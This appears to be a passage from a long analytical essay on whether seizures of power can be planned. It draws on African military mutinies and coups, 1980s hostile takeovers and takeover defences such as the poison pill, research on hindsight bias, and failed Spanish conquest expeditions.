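| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002 | Plans to discharge soldiers | Failed in the main city, Abidjan. Rebels held the north, and a civil war began |
| Madagascar, 2009 | Orders to repress protesters | Succeeded. The president resigned, and the opposition leader Andry Rajoelina took over |
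| Mali, 2012 | Poor equipment for a war in the north | Succeeded. The president fled |

Improvisers succeeded in five of the eight cases, or 63 per cent, slightly better than coups in general. With so few cases, the rate could have been 38 or 88 per cent if two had turned out differently, so this doesn't show that improvisers do better, but it does suggest that they aren't hopeless.

Mutineers who go on to attack the government are also a selected group. In the other 151 mutinies, soldiers mostly took what they could get and went back to barracks. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2017, for example, the government promised some 8,500 soldiers about $19,000 each, when average income was about $1,400 a year. Soldiers may go further mainly when they discover that the government is too weak to stop them. That would be opportunism, and their odds would be good for the reason Capozza describes.

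Several of the eight were not really improvised. In Burkina Faso, Sankara's friend Blaise Compaoré had held out with his commandos for months before they marched on the capital, where Sankara's allies were expecting them. In Ivory Coast, the rebels of 2002 struck Abidjan and two northern cities on the same night, which implies a plan.

In Sierra Leone, participants disagreed about whether the coup was planned. Enlisted men insisted to the researcher Maggie Dwyer that they had gone to the capital to protest about conditions at the front, while officers told her that the mutiny was a trick to get the men there. After winning, the officers had some reason to claim they had intended a coup all along. But if they were telling the truth, they had found a way to recruit a large force while keeping the coup secret. They had to reveal only a plan to complain, which carried a much lighter penalty than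 a coup if anyone informed.

Mutinies may also help later plotters by showing officers how weakly a government responds. Schiel and colleagues estimate that the risk of a coup attempt is about 2.1 per cent one year after a mutiny and about 1 per cent after ten years. This link is not very firm, because it loses statistical significance when they also account for the time since the last coup attempt. They also found that past coups did not predict mutinies.

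### Bamako, Antananarivo and Niamey

In Mali on 21 March 2012, the defence minister went to the Kati barracks, near the capital, Bamako, to calm soldiers who were angry about the war against rebels in the north. The soldiers threw stones at him, broke into the armoury and drove to the city. They seized the state broadcaster and attacked the palace, and President Amadou Toumani Touré slipped away with some of his guards. He was due to leave office after an election the following month and had little reason to fight to the end.

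If the mutineers' own account is true, they had planned none of the decisive steps before they broke into the armoury. They did know to go to the television station, so even this "accidental" coup followed a template. The lack of a plan showed afterwards. Paratroopers loyal to Touré tried and failed to retake power at the end of April, and soldiers loyal to Sanogo later massacred some of them. In the confusion after the coup, rebels overran half the country, the opposite of what the mutineers had wanted.

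Madagascar's coup of October 2025 began with young people protesting in the capital, Antananarivo, and other cities about water shortages and power cuts. After more than two weeks, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit, refused to act against the protesters and urged other soldiers to do the same. Gendarmes and other troops joined them within days. President Rajoelina fled abroad, and on 14 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced on national radio that the army had taken power.

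People in Madagascar understood what it meant when CAPSAT changed sides, because the same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. In Singh's terms, its history made the announcement believable. Officers deciding what to do could recall how the previous crisis had ended and expect their colleagues to remember it too. It is unclear how much Randrianirina had planned. The government had jailed him for several months from late 2023 on suspicion of encouraging a mutiny, so he may have wanted to seize power for some time, but he did not organise the protests that gave him the opportunity.

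Soldiers attacked Niger's capital, Niamey, on the night of 28–29 August 2026 and lost. The country's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had taken power in a 2023 coup, promising to deal with jihadist insurgents, but the violence got worse. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou describes how lower-ranking soldiers came to resent bearing the burden of a war they had little say in. In 2025, the garrison at Termit mutinied and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

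The attackers included soldiers from the front. They seized the international airport and Air Base 101, where Russia's Africa Corps has troops, according to Premium Times' *Niger* (2026). They also tried to enter the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that the presidential guard drove them back and later recaptured the base with Russian help. State television went off the air for just over an hour.

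Soldiers from two regions can hardly have converged on the capital on the same night by chance, so somebody planned at least the journey and the first targets. It is less clear whether they planned to take power. They broadcast no political demands, according to a report by the Fides news agency in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026). Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded three days later that the public evidence did not yet show an organised attempt to seize power. If they did want power, an hour without state television was probably their best chance to persuade the rest of the army, but they said nothing during it.

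The government has given two accounts. It first called the attack a "mouvement d'humeur", a fit of temper. Within days, state television showed a captain who accused France, several neighbouring countries and associates of the deposed president of backing it, allAfrica reports. France called the charge "pure fiction". The first account would help a junta look secure, while the second would help it justify purging its army. By mid-September Tchiani had dismissed the army chief, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, whom he had appointed after the 2023 coup, and had reportedly put him under house arrest, according to Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026). The authorities gave no reason for the dismissal.

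The attackers in Niamey appear to have prepared more than the mutineers of Kati did, but they achieved much less. The main difference was in the leaders they faced. Touré left, while Tchiani had commanded the presidential guard for years before he took power, and its men fought for him. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this comparison does not suggest that better preparation leads to success.

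### What nobody wrote down

None of these datasets records depth of planning. Powell and Thyne's list of coups by country codes each attempt as 2 for success or 1 for failure. They entered the Niger attack provisionally as a coup attempt on the day it happened, before anyone could know what the soldiers had intended. The Cline Center adds the type of coup and who started it, and Singh adds rank. Schiel and colleagues give the day and place where each mutiny began. A coder can get all of this from newspapers, but newspapers rarely report when plotters decided on a step such as taking the radio station.

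Even the number of people involved is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues had to infer participation from labels in the Cline Center's data, treating coups with broad popular support as large and those labelled conspiracies as small. Of the 82 large coups, 87 per cent succeeded, while none of the 198 small ones did. But the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that never became attempts, so by definition none of the small ones could have succeeded.

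News reports include some signs of planning, for failed coups as well as successful ones. Researchers could record how many sites the plotters attacked in the first hour, whether units from different barracks moved together, and how soon someone read out a prepared statement. They would have to compare plotters of the same rank, because a general can send troops to six places with very little planning. Niamey would score high on the first two measures and Kati low on both.

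## Can taking over companies be reduced to a procedure?

Corporate raiders in the 1980s came closer than coup-makers or revolutionaries to having a repeatable method. They used much the same steps against one American company after another, and did well until the targets' lawyers learned to block them. Takeovers are also easier to study than coups, because bidders have to publish their offers, and if the two sides go to court, directors and bankers have to testify about what they decided and when.

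### Votes, stakes and offers

Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors appoint its managers. Anyone with more than half the votes can therefore replace the board. A friendly buyer negotiates with the directors, while a hostile one appeals directly to the shareholders.

A raider usually begins by quietly buying shares on the stock market. In the United States, a buyer whose stake passes 5 per cent must disclose the stake and its purpose. In the 1980s buyers had ten days to do this and could keep buying in the meantime. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has since cut the deadline to five business days. The share price tends to jump when the news comes out, so the shares bought before disclosure are often the cheapest.

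The raider can then make a tender offer, a public bid to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price before a deadline. Or it can start a proxy fight, in which it asks other shareholders to let it cast their votes for its board candidates. A proxy fight costs much less, but the raider has to persuade shareholders who may know little about it.

### Why small shareholders refuse a good offer

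*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that a badly run company may not attract a raider if many small holders own its shares, because the raider cannot count on buying the company cheaply, improving it and keeping the gain.

Suppose a raider offers $115 for a share that is worth $100 now and would be worth $130 under its control. A small shareholder knows her few shares won't decide the result. If the bid succeeds, she does better by keeping a share worth $130. If it fails, she still has a share worth $100, whatever she did. So she keeps it, the other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid fails, although they would all have gained from it. To get any shares, the raider must offer $130, but then it makes no profit on them and still has to pay its lawyers and bankers.

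A secret first stake helps with this. If the company has a million shares and the bid costs $2 million, a raider who bought 5 per cent at $100 a share gains $1.5 million on that stake but loses $500,000 overall. A raider with 10 per cent gains $3 million on the stake and makes $1 million overall.

The raider can also make it costly to hold out. Grossman and Hart analysed rules that a company could write into its charter to keep shareholders who didn't sell from sharing fully in the gains. Raiders in the 1980s did something similar without such rules by making two-tier offers, in which they paid cash for just enough shares to get control and planned to force the other shareholders to accept something worth less.

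### One procedure, many targets

T. Boone Pickens, who ran the Texas oil company Mesa Petroleum, was among the best-known raiders. The Delaware judge Carolyn Berger reviewed his record in *Mesa Petroleum Co. v. Unocal Corporation* (1985). In 1982 he bid for Cities Service, which had bid for Mesa, and made about $40 million when Cities bought back its shares. The next year he built up a 3 per cent stake in Superior Oil and sold it back for a profit of about $32 million. He made almost $89 million from his campaign against Phillips Petroleum, shortly before the one against Unocal.

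Pickens had not won control of any of these companies, but he could keep trying because he made so much money when he failed. In Capozza's formula for coups, the minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile depends on how much the plotters would lose by failing, so an attacker who profits from failure has reason to try at almost any odds.

Other raiders lacked the money they needed, and the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert raised it for them. Its star salesman, Michael Milken, specialised in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. He had built a network of insurers, pension funds and savings banks that bought them. According to *King of junk*, Drexel decided to use these investors to finance hostile bids, and in 1985 its bonds helped a much smaller company take over National Can. Bonds also supplied $660 million of the $1.2 billion that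 Carl Icahn paid for the airline TWA. The New York Review of Books reports that new issues of junk bonds grew from less than $2 billion a year in the early 1980s to about $31 billion a year between 1986 and 1989, and that almost two-thirds of the money raised in those later years went into mergers and acquisitions.

A raider didn't need to have the money when it made its offer, because Drexel would write a letter saying it was "highly confident" that it could raise the money. In April 1986 a court held that such a letter was all the financing a shell company needed to make a legal tender offer, as the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton told his clients in *Boot-Strap, Junk-Bond Tender Offers* (1986). The letter worked a little like the victory broadcast that Singh recommends to coup-makers, since Drexel could raise the money more easily if investors already believed it would.

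A raider with a stake in the target, a two-tier offer and a letter from Drexel could try to take over a company many times the raider's size without working out a new plan. But the method depended heavily on one bank. Drexel agreed in December 1988 to plead guilty to six felonies and forced Milken out in 1989. The junk-bond market weakened that September, and Drexel's parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drexel* (1990).

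### Unocal, spring 1985

Unocal was a Los Angeles oil company and one of the largest corporations in the country. Mesa and its partners had bought 13.6 per cent of it on the stock market. On 8 April 1985 they offered $54 a share in cash for another 64 million shares, which would give them just over half. Mesa would then use its majority to force through a merger in which the remaining shareholders received securities nominally worth $54 a share. These would rank behind Unocal's other debts. *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law* (Thompson, 2025) notes that their real value might have been only a fraction of that.

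Suppose the securities were worth $40. If every holder accepted the offer, each would get cash for about 43 per cent of their shares and an average of about $46 a share overall. Anyone who refused would get $40 a share if the bid succeeded. Even a holder who thought Unocal was worth $60 should therefore accept, because one refusal wouldn't stop the bid. Pickens had reversed the free-rider problem, in which holders do better by refusing a bid they expect to succeed.

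Unocal's directors met on 13 April for more than nine hours, without an agenda or written materials. Their bankers said that $54 was too low and suggested that Unocal buy back its own shares in exchange for debt. Two days later the board approved an offer of $72 a share in debt for up to 87.2 million shares, about as many as other shareholders would still hold if Mesa's bid succeeded. The offer excluded Mesa and would take effect only if Mesa got its 64 million shares. Pickens would in that case control a company with more than $6 billion of new debt.

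Shareholders soon noticed that if they all held out for $72, Mesa's bid would fail and Unocal would not have to buy anything. On 22 April the board agreed to buy 50 million shares whatever Mesa did.

Mesa sued over its exclusion. Berger ruled for Mesa on Monday 13 May. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted an appeal on Tuesday, received written arguments on Wednesday, heard the lawyers on Thursday and reversed Berger's ruling on Friday morning. It held that directors may resist a bid if they have reasonable grounds to see a threat and their response is proportionate to it. Pickens had nearly conceded his proxy fight. Analysts expected Unocal's shares to fall if it went ahead with its offer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight* put the possible loss to Pickens's group at $308 million or more. Within days the two sides settled and Mesa gave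 up its bid.

| Step | When its author chose it | Routine or improvised? |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa buys a large stake | Before the bid | Routine for Pickens |
| Mesa makes a two-tier offer | Before or on 8 April | Routine for raiders |
| Unocal offers to buy its own shares | 13–15 April | A known defence, with terms worked out in days |
| Unocal excludes Mesa | By 15 April | Improvised, and legally untested |
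| Unocal drops its condition for 50 million shares | 22 April | Improvised when holders hesitated |
| Mesa sues | After the exclusion | A routine step, in response to a new one |

Pickens's procedure took him as far as the offer, but Unocal decided the contest by excluding him from its own offer to buy back shares, and he seems to have had no answer ready. He could hardly have found one in earlier cases, since even Unocal's lawyers had to advise the board without a precedent, as Spamann, Ravich and Brem (2014) recount in *The Battle for Unocal*. The SEC banned such selective offers in 1986, so other companies could not use the same defense for long.

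### The poison pill

Lipton had been looking for a defence that any company could use. In Wachtell Lipton's *Takeovers* (1983), a memo from his law firm, he told clients that lawsuits, charter amendments and counter-bids had all had some success but that none worked generally. He proposed a defence, soon called the poison pill, that gives every shareholder except the raider the right to buy new shares very cheaply if the raider's stake passes a set limit.

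Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and a raider buys 200 of them for $20,000. This triggers the pill. For each of the other 800 shares, the holder may now buy two new shares for the price of one. If every holder does so, the company issues 1,600 shares and takes in $80,000. It is now worth $180,000, divided among 2,600 shares, or about $69 a share. The raider's stake has shrunk from 20 per cent to less than 8 per cent, and the raider has lost about $6,150.

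Lipton's first version was weaker, penalising a raider only for merging with the target after winning control. In July 1985 the financier James Goldsmith threatened to trigger such a pill at Crown Zellerbach, a paper company, and its managers negotiated a deal with him. By 1987 Lipton's firm was offering clients a new plan that deterred anyone from buying 20 per cent or more.

The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan* credits the invention of the poison pill to Lipton and his colleagues. Anderson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*, disagrees. He compared the texts of 3,500 pills using software and statistical methods that epidemiologists use to trace outbreaks, and found that the first pills were modest changes to an existing kind of contract and that several law firms improved them over about a decade. Skadden Arps, a rival firm that had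 opposed the pill, added its most important feature. Anderson's evidence is better than that of the archive, which has an interest in protecting a founder's reputation. By his account, the pill was closer to an emergent strategy than to one man's design, though Lipton clearly intended from the start to stop raiders.

Most companies waited to see whether the pill was legal. The Delaware Supreme Court approved it in November 1985 in *Moran v. Household International*, and by the following July more than 190 listed companies had one (SEC 1986). According to Wachtell Lipton's *Share Purchase Rights Plans* (1985), the court reasoned that managers who prepare for a hostile bid in advance may be less likely to judge badly under pressure. The firm's *Takeover Response Checklist* (1986) advised companies to rehearse their responses to imaginary offers. Boards could now adopt a plan already tested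 in court instead of improvising, as Unocal's directors had done for nine hours.

### A defence that makes raiders look a year ahead

Only a company's directors can cancel its pill, so a raider now had to replace the board before buying the shares. This was still possible where all the directors stood for election every year. But by 1998 most large American companies had a staggered board, usually split into three groups, with one group standing each year. At these companies, a raider had to win two elections at least a year apart.

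Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, use an example to explain why the wait between elections deters bidders. A company is worth $100 now and is equally likely to be worth $130 or $70 in a year. The bidder could run it better, so the company is always worth 20 per cent more to the bidder than to anyone else. To win the first election, the bidder has to offer shareholders a firm price, say $110, and keep the offer open until the second. If the company does well, shareholders will turn down $110 for something worth $130. If it does badly, they will accept, and the bidder will pay $110 for a company worth $84 to it. The bidder would gain nothing if the company did well and lose $26 if it did badly, so it doesn't bid. If it could win the whole board in one election, it could wait to see how the company did before naming a price.

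Raiders managed with little foresight partly because they could complete a takeover within weeks. A staggered board makes them commit to a price for a year without knowing what the company will be worth by the end of it.

Bebchuk and colleagues studied 92 hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000, 45 of them against companies whose staggered boards a bidder could not get around:

| Outcome for an average target | Without such a board | With one |
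|---|---|---|
| Stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| Sold to the first bidder | 34% | 14% |
| Sold to another bidder | 32% | 25% |

No bidder in the study won control of a staggered board through an election, but this is limited evidence because only one of the contests reached even a first shareholder vote. The sample also leaves out raiders who were deterred by a staggered board and never bid, so the study probably understates how well the defence works.

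Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, asks whether anyone should be shocked that takeover defences work. Takeover lawyers, at least, underestimated one defence, the staggered board. Those surveyed by Bebchuk and colleagues guessed on average that it raised a target's chance of staying independent by 5 percentage points, but the study's estimate was 27.

Most companies had not planned this either. About three-quarters of the staggered boards in a larger sample dated from before 1990. Shareholders had approved them when they were a fairly weak defence, and the boards became a strong one only after a 1989 ruling seemed to let directors keep a pill for as long as they held office. This often left shareholders worse off. Those whose companies stayed independent earned about 18 per cent in the nine months after a bid, against 55 per cent for those whose companies were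 sold.

### From raider to activist

Some investors adapted by no longer seeking control. An activist hedge fund buys a minority stake, often between 5 and 10 per cent, and presses the board to sell a division, pay out cash or replace the chief executive. It can usually stay below the level that triggers a poison pill. If the directors refuse, it can try to win a few seats in a proxy fight, which a staggered board doesn't prevent.

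*Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) treats the two methods as opposite responses to free riding by other shareholders. A hostile bidder has to pay small shareholders for improvements it hasn't made yet. An activist avoids this by leaving most of the shares with their owners, but then it bears all the costs while they get most of the gains. Burkart and Lee argue that activists can do better by arranging for someone else to buy the company.

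Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, found that American activist funds achieved all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of their campaigns between 2001 and 2006. This is not comparable with the 34 per cent success rate of first bidders against ordinary boards in the 1990s, because the activists asked for much less. Like the raiders before them, they began by quietly buying a stake, but they then made demands that the defences didn't block.

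### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, 2025–26

Hostile bids for whole companies still happen. In 2025 David Ellison's company Skydance bought the film studio Paramount for $8 billion and then pursued the much larger Warner Bros. Discovery. Paramount approached Warner's management first and later complained that Warner had never seriously engaged. In December Warner agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Paramount answered with a hostile offer for the entire company, including the news channel CNN.

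Warner's board repeatedly backed Netflix. Paramount then raised its offer to $31 a share, Netflix withdrew, and Warner's directors signed a merger agreement with Paramount in late February 2026. According to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, shareholders approved the deal in April, the Justice Department said in June that it would not intervene, and the companies settled a lawsuit by several states in September. Twelve state attorneys general had fought the deal, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*. It closed on 6 October, and Warner's shareholders received about $31.02 a share in cash, or $81 billion in all.

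Paramount fixed its aim early but switched from a friendly approach to a hostile one and back again, so this is a case of replanning. The hostile offer was a standard move, and it seems to have worked by putting pressure on a board that could still refuse. As in Pickens's bids, outside money let the bidder pursue a company far bigger than itself. Some of that money came from funds in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which expected to hold nearly half of the equity without any votes. Ellison may also have had a political advantage. President Trump had a long relationship with the Ellison family and had said that it was "imperative that CNN be sold", though nobody has shown that this affected the regulators.

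Paramount could not have planned the decisive step, because Netflix took it. Netflix might have raised its own offer instead of withdrawing.

### What the courts do for the winner

Corporate takeovers are good evidence that people can replace foresight with a known procedure until their opponents learn it. The raiders' advantage was brief: Drexel began financing large hostile bids in about 1985, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in November 1985. Defenders learned quickly because a few law firms advised many companies and could copy a successful document word for word, which no government facing a guerrilla war could do.

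But a raider, unlike a conqueror or coup-maker, can rely on the courts. Once it has the votes, they will make the old directors leave, so it needs no plan for holding on to what it has taken. If it loses, it stays free and sometimes makes a profit. Which methods work also depends on the courts and the takeover rules. British boards may not use a poison pill, because the rules there forbid directors to frustrate a bid without the shareholders' consent. Both sides also accept the courts' rulings. Pickens called the Unocal ruling "a real killer blow" to shareholders, but he obeyed it.

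## How hindsight and missing failures distort the record

People who study seizures of power already know who won, and can usually read far more about winners than about losers. Knowing the result makes a success look more planned than it was. The missing failures make the winners' methods look more effective than they were, and since many famous winners took enormous risks, boldness tends to be overrated.

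### What the outcome does to judgment

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage gave each side some advantages. For instance, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the ground suited their way of fighting.

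Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. These are the average estimates from one version, with 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this one had happened |
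|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions, using two historical events and two psychotherapy cases, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Someone who had seen several identical wars could reasonably raise the estimate after another Gurkha victory. But people who learn from an outcome this way should at least know that they have changed their minds, and Fischhoff's students mostly did not. He told 80 others to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. Another group guessed what uninformed students had answered, and knowing the outcome raised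 their guesses by 8.7 points.

The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how much it mattered that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won gave this fact an average of 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Estimating how deeply a seizure of power was planned also depends on judging which facts mattered. Fischhoff thinks people fit an outcome into what they already know so easily that they don't notice doing it. He compares reasoning back from an outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

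FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The successful one, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), closely repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 73 per cent of people who knew the outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who didn't.

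One failed replication, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The other found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that there is none. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the effect is probably real. Its size among professional historians is much less certain, since they know far more about the alternatives than a student who has read one paragraph.

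Outcomes also change how people rate a decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found the same effect. Cortés's refusal to retreat to the coast in 1520 looks like excellent judgment because the Tlaxcalans took him in, but it would probably look like madness if they had killed him.

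### The same victors, different odds

Suppose that people make 1,000 improvised attempts to seize power, of which 5 per cent succeed, and 20 carefully planned ones, of which 30 per cent succeed. There would then be 50 successful improvisers and 6 successful planners. Someone who studied only these 56 victors would find that 89 per cent had improvised, and might recommend improvising, although planned attempts were six times as likely to succeed.

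A record that includes only the victors can just as easily make planning look more effective than it was. If 1,000 people plan and 5 per cent of them succeed, while 20 improvise and 30 per cent of them succeed, then 89 per cent of the victors will be planners. Biographers would praise their foresight, although improvisers were more likely to succeed.

The ratio of improvisers to planners among the victors is the product of two other ratios:

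(improvised attempts ÷ planned attempts) × (improvised success rate ÷ planned success rate)

In the original example this is 50 × 1/6, or about 8.3. A list of victors gives only the 8.3, and many combinations of attempts and success rates could produce it. Every row of this table leaves the same 50 improvisers and 6 planners:

| Improvised attempts | Planned attempts | Improvised success rate | Planned success rate |
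|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 30% |
| 500 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 120 | 50% | 5% |

Improvisers may outnumber planners for the simple reason that improvising is cheaper and doesn't require months of secrecy.

### Why boldness looks good

Risk-taking can look beneficial when failures are missing from the record, even if it does no good on average. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, explained why in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Firms that do badly tend to close, and business writers prefer to describe successful ones. People who learn from the firms around them therefore see too few failures.

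Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $5 million. Of 100 bold firms, half earn $15 million, and the other half lose $5 million and close. Both groups average $5 million. But someone who studies only the surviving firms will find that the bold ones earn three times as much as the cautious ones, and may conclude that boldness raises profits. Denrell uses the same reasoning to show that putting all resources into one project can look better than spreading them out, and that acting without good information can look better than acting with it.

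According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell had the idea at a seminar where the speaker said that people who had founded several companies persisted after early failures and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a spectacular failure requires the same qualities, because someone who gives up early or persuades nobody can't lose very much. He says people call such behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. Cortés, for example, grounded his ships so that his men could not leave. After the battle at Mabila, Hernando de Soto hid from his men that supply ships were waiting on the coast, and led them inland again.

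Even a long run of success is less informative about skill than it seems. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) built a simple model in which the average skill of the survivors rises at first but can eventually fall as selection continues. Pizarro's thirty years of survival in the Americas suggest that he was skilled, but not that he was more skilled than captains who survived for ten years.

### The conquistadors who failed

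Historians of the Spanish conquest have concentrated on a few famous men and on the Aztec and Inca empires, as Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, point out. Within about twenty years of Cortés's victory, at least five other captains led sizeable expeditions that won no empire:

| Leader and destination | Spaniards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | About 600 | Sickness and hunger destroyed the settlement within months |
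| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 ashore | Four men reached Mexico eight years later |
| Pedro de Alvarado, northern Inca empire, 1534 | About 500 | Many of his followers froze in the Andes, and other Spaniards had got there before him |
| Hernando de Soto, Florida and inland, 1539 | More than 600 | He died in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico |
| Francisco Vásquez de Coronado, north of Mexico, 1540 | More than 300 | He found no rich cities and turned back |

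These men were at least as bold as Pizarro, who had 168 men at Cajamarca. Most also had relevant experience. Narváez had helped conquer Cuba before Cortés captured him in Mexico, Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains, and Soto had been at Cajamarca. A history textbook from Macmillan describes Soto as setting out to find another Peru. Boldness, experience and a model to follow therefore can't explain why Cortés and Pizarro succeeded where the others failed. A better explanation is that Cortés and Pizarro found rich empires with many discontented subjects, and reached them before other Spaniards did.

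These failures don't show that better planning would have helped. Narváez planned poorly, marching inland and sending his ships ahead to a harbour, and the two parties never met again. His men built makeshift boats to escape, and most drowned or starved. But Ayllón prepared with some care. He got a royal contract, sent a ship to scout the coast the year before, and took captives from the region as interpreters. The interpreters ran away soon after he landed, and he died within months.

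Dyck notes that most histories of Peru mention Alvarado's expedition only in passing. The historian W. George Lovell, whose book *Death in the Snow* fills this gap, calls it a "doomed venture" and Alvarado reckless. He may well be right, though the same words could easily describe Pizarro's march over the mountains towards a far larger army. Lovell counts 1,184 Indigenous people whom Alvarado forced to join the expedition. Historians have also largely ignored the Welsers, a German banking family who governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556. Their captains searched for gold and enslaved people but conquered nothing like Peru.

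The Spanish kept fighting in Chile but never finished conquering it. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south, where the Mapuche had no single ruler for him to seize. They killed him in an uprising in 1553. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca, Tupac Amaru. The Spanish then lost their towns in the south of the mainland.

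Since force had not worked, Spanish officials agreed to hold peace conferences, or *parlamentos*. The officials had to adopt much of the Mapuche way of negotiating, according to Americas Quarterly. In the mid-seventeenth century, another uprising so enraged the people of Concepción that they turned on their own authorities (Velloso, 2023). The Mapuche kept most of their land until Chile's army occupied it in the 1880s.

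Spaniards also proposed conquests that they never attempted. In 1576 the governor of the Philippines, Francisco de Sande, told Philip II that 4,000 to 6,000 men would be enough to conquer China. The king told him to stay on good terms with the Chinese. Ten years later, colonists in Manila proposed a larger expedition with Japanese and Filipino auxiliaries, which would very probably have ended in disaster. Because the king never sent it, nobody counts it as a failure of Spanish methods, and those methods look better than they would if he had been less cautious.

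### How weak were the conquerors?

The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues more broadly that Europeans were weaker than their later reputation suggests. In *Empires of the Weak*, he writes that their expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". In *Myths of military revolution*, he disputes the view, held by many historians, that Europeans conquered other continents with the better guns, tactics and states that constant war at home had produced. He argues that overseas expeditions lacked the features that had supposedly made European armies superior. Before the Industrial Revolution, he writes, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong states.

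*Empires of the Weak* argues that small, semi-private bands did most of the conquering overseas, according to the Asian Review of Books. When the Portuguese and the Habsburgs sent large forces to North Africa, they used huge numbers of men and huge sums of money and gained very little. In 1698 Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications. European states lost to the Ottomans more often than they won in North Africa and eastern Europe, according to the Times Higher Education review of the book.

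Sharman is right that people who think only of Mexico and Peru will overrate the conquerors. His argument is less convincing for the later eighteenth century. In the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India and the support of a much stronger navy, and both helped it defeat the kingdom of Mysore. Sharman also chooses his examples, as his opponents do, and neither a list of European defeats nor a list of victories can establish a success rate.

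No historian appears to have published a count of conquest expeditions by outcome. The royal contracts that captains signed before leaving would be a good place to start, because the clerks who wrote them didn't know how the expeditions would end. Del Vas Mingo (1985) traces these contracts through the sixteenth century, including the decades before 1573 when they were the main legal instrument for settling new lands. A list based on them would miss some expeditions, such as Cortés's march inland, which he made without a contract. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count captains who signed a contract but never sailed.

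### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists have often studied only the countries where the event they want to explain took place. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) tests whether their conclusions hold when other countries are added. Several scholars had concluded that controlling workers helps a poor country grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers.

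Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how much they repressed labour, and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world the figure was 7 per cent, and countries with more repression, if anything, grew slightly more slowly.

Geddes also tested Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to set off revolutions. Skocpol had checked some of her other claims against countries without revolutions, but not this one. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that she thought had the landowners and villages Skocpol's theory requires, and checked whether a revolution came within twenty years of a defeat in which the country was invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats led to no revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without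 a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

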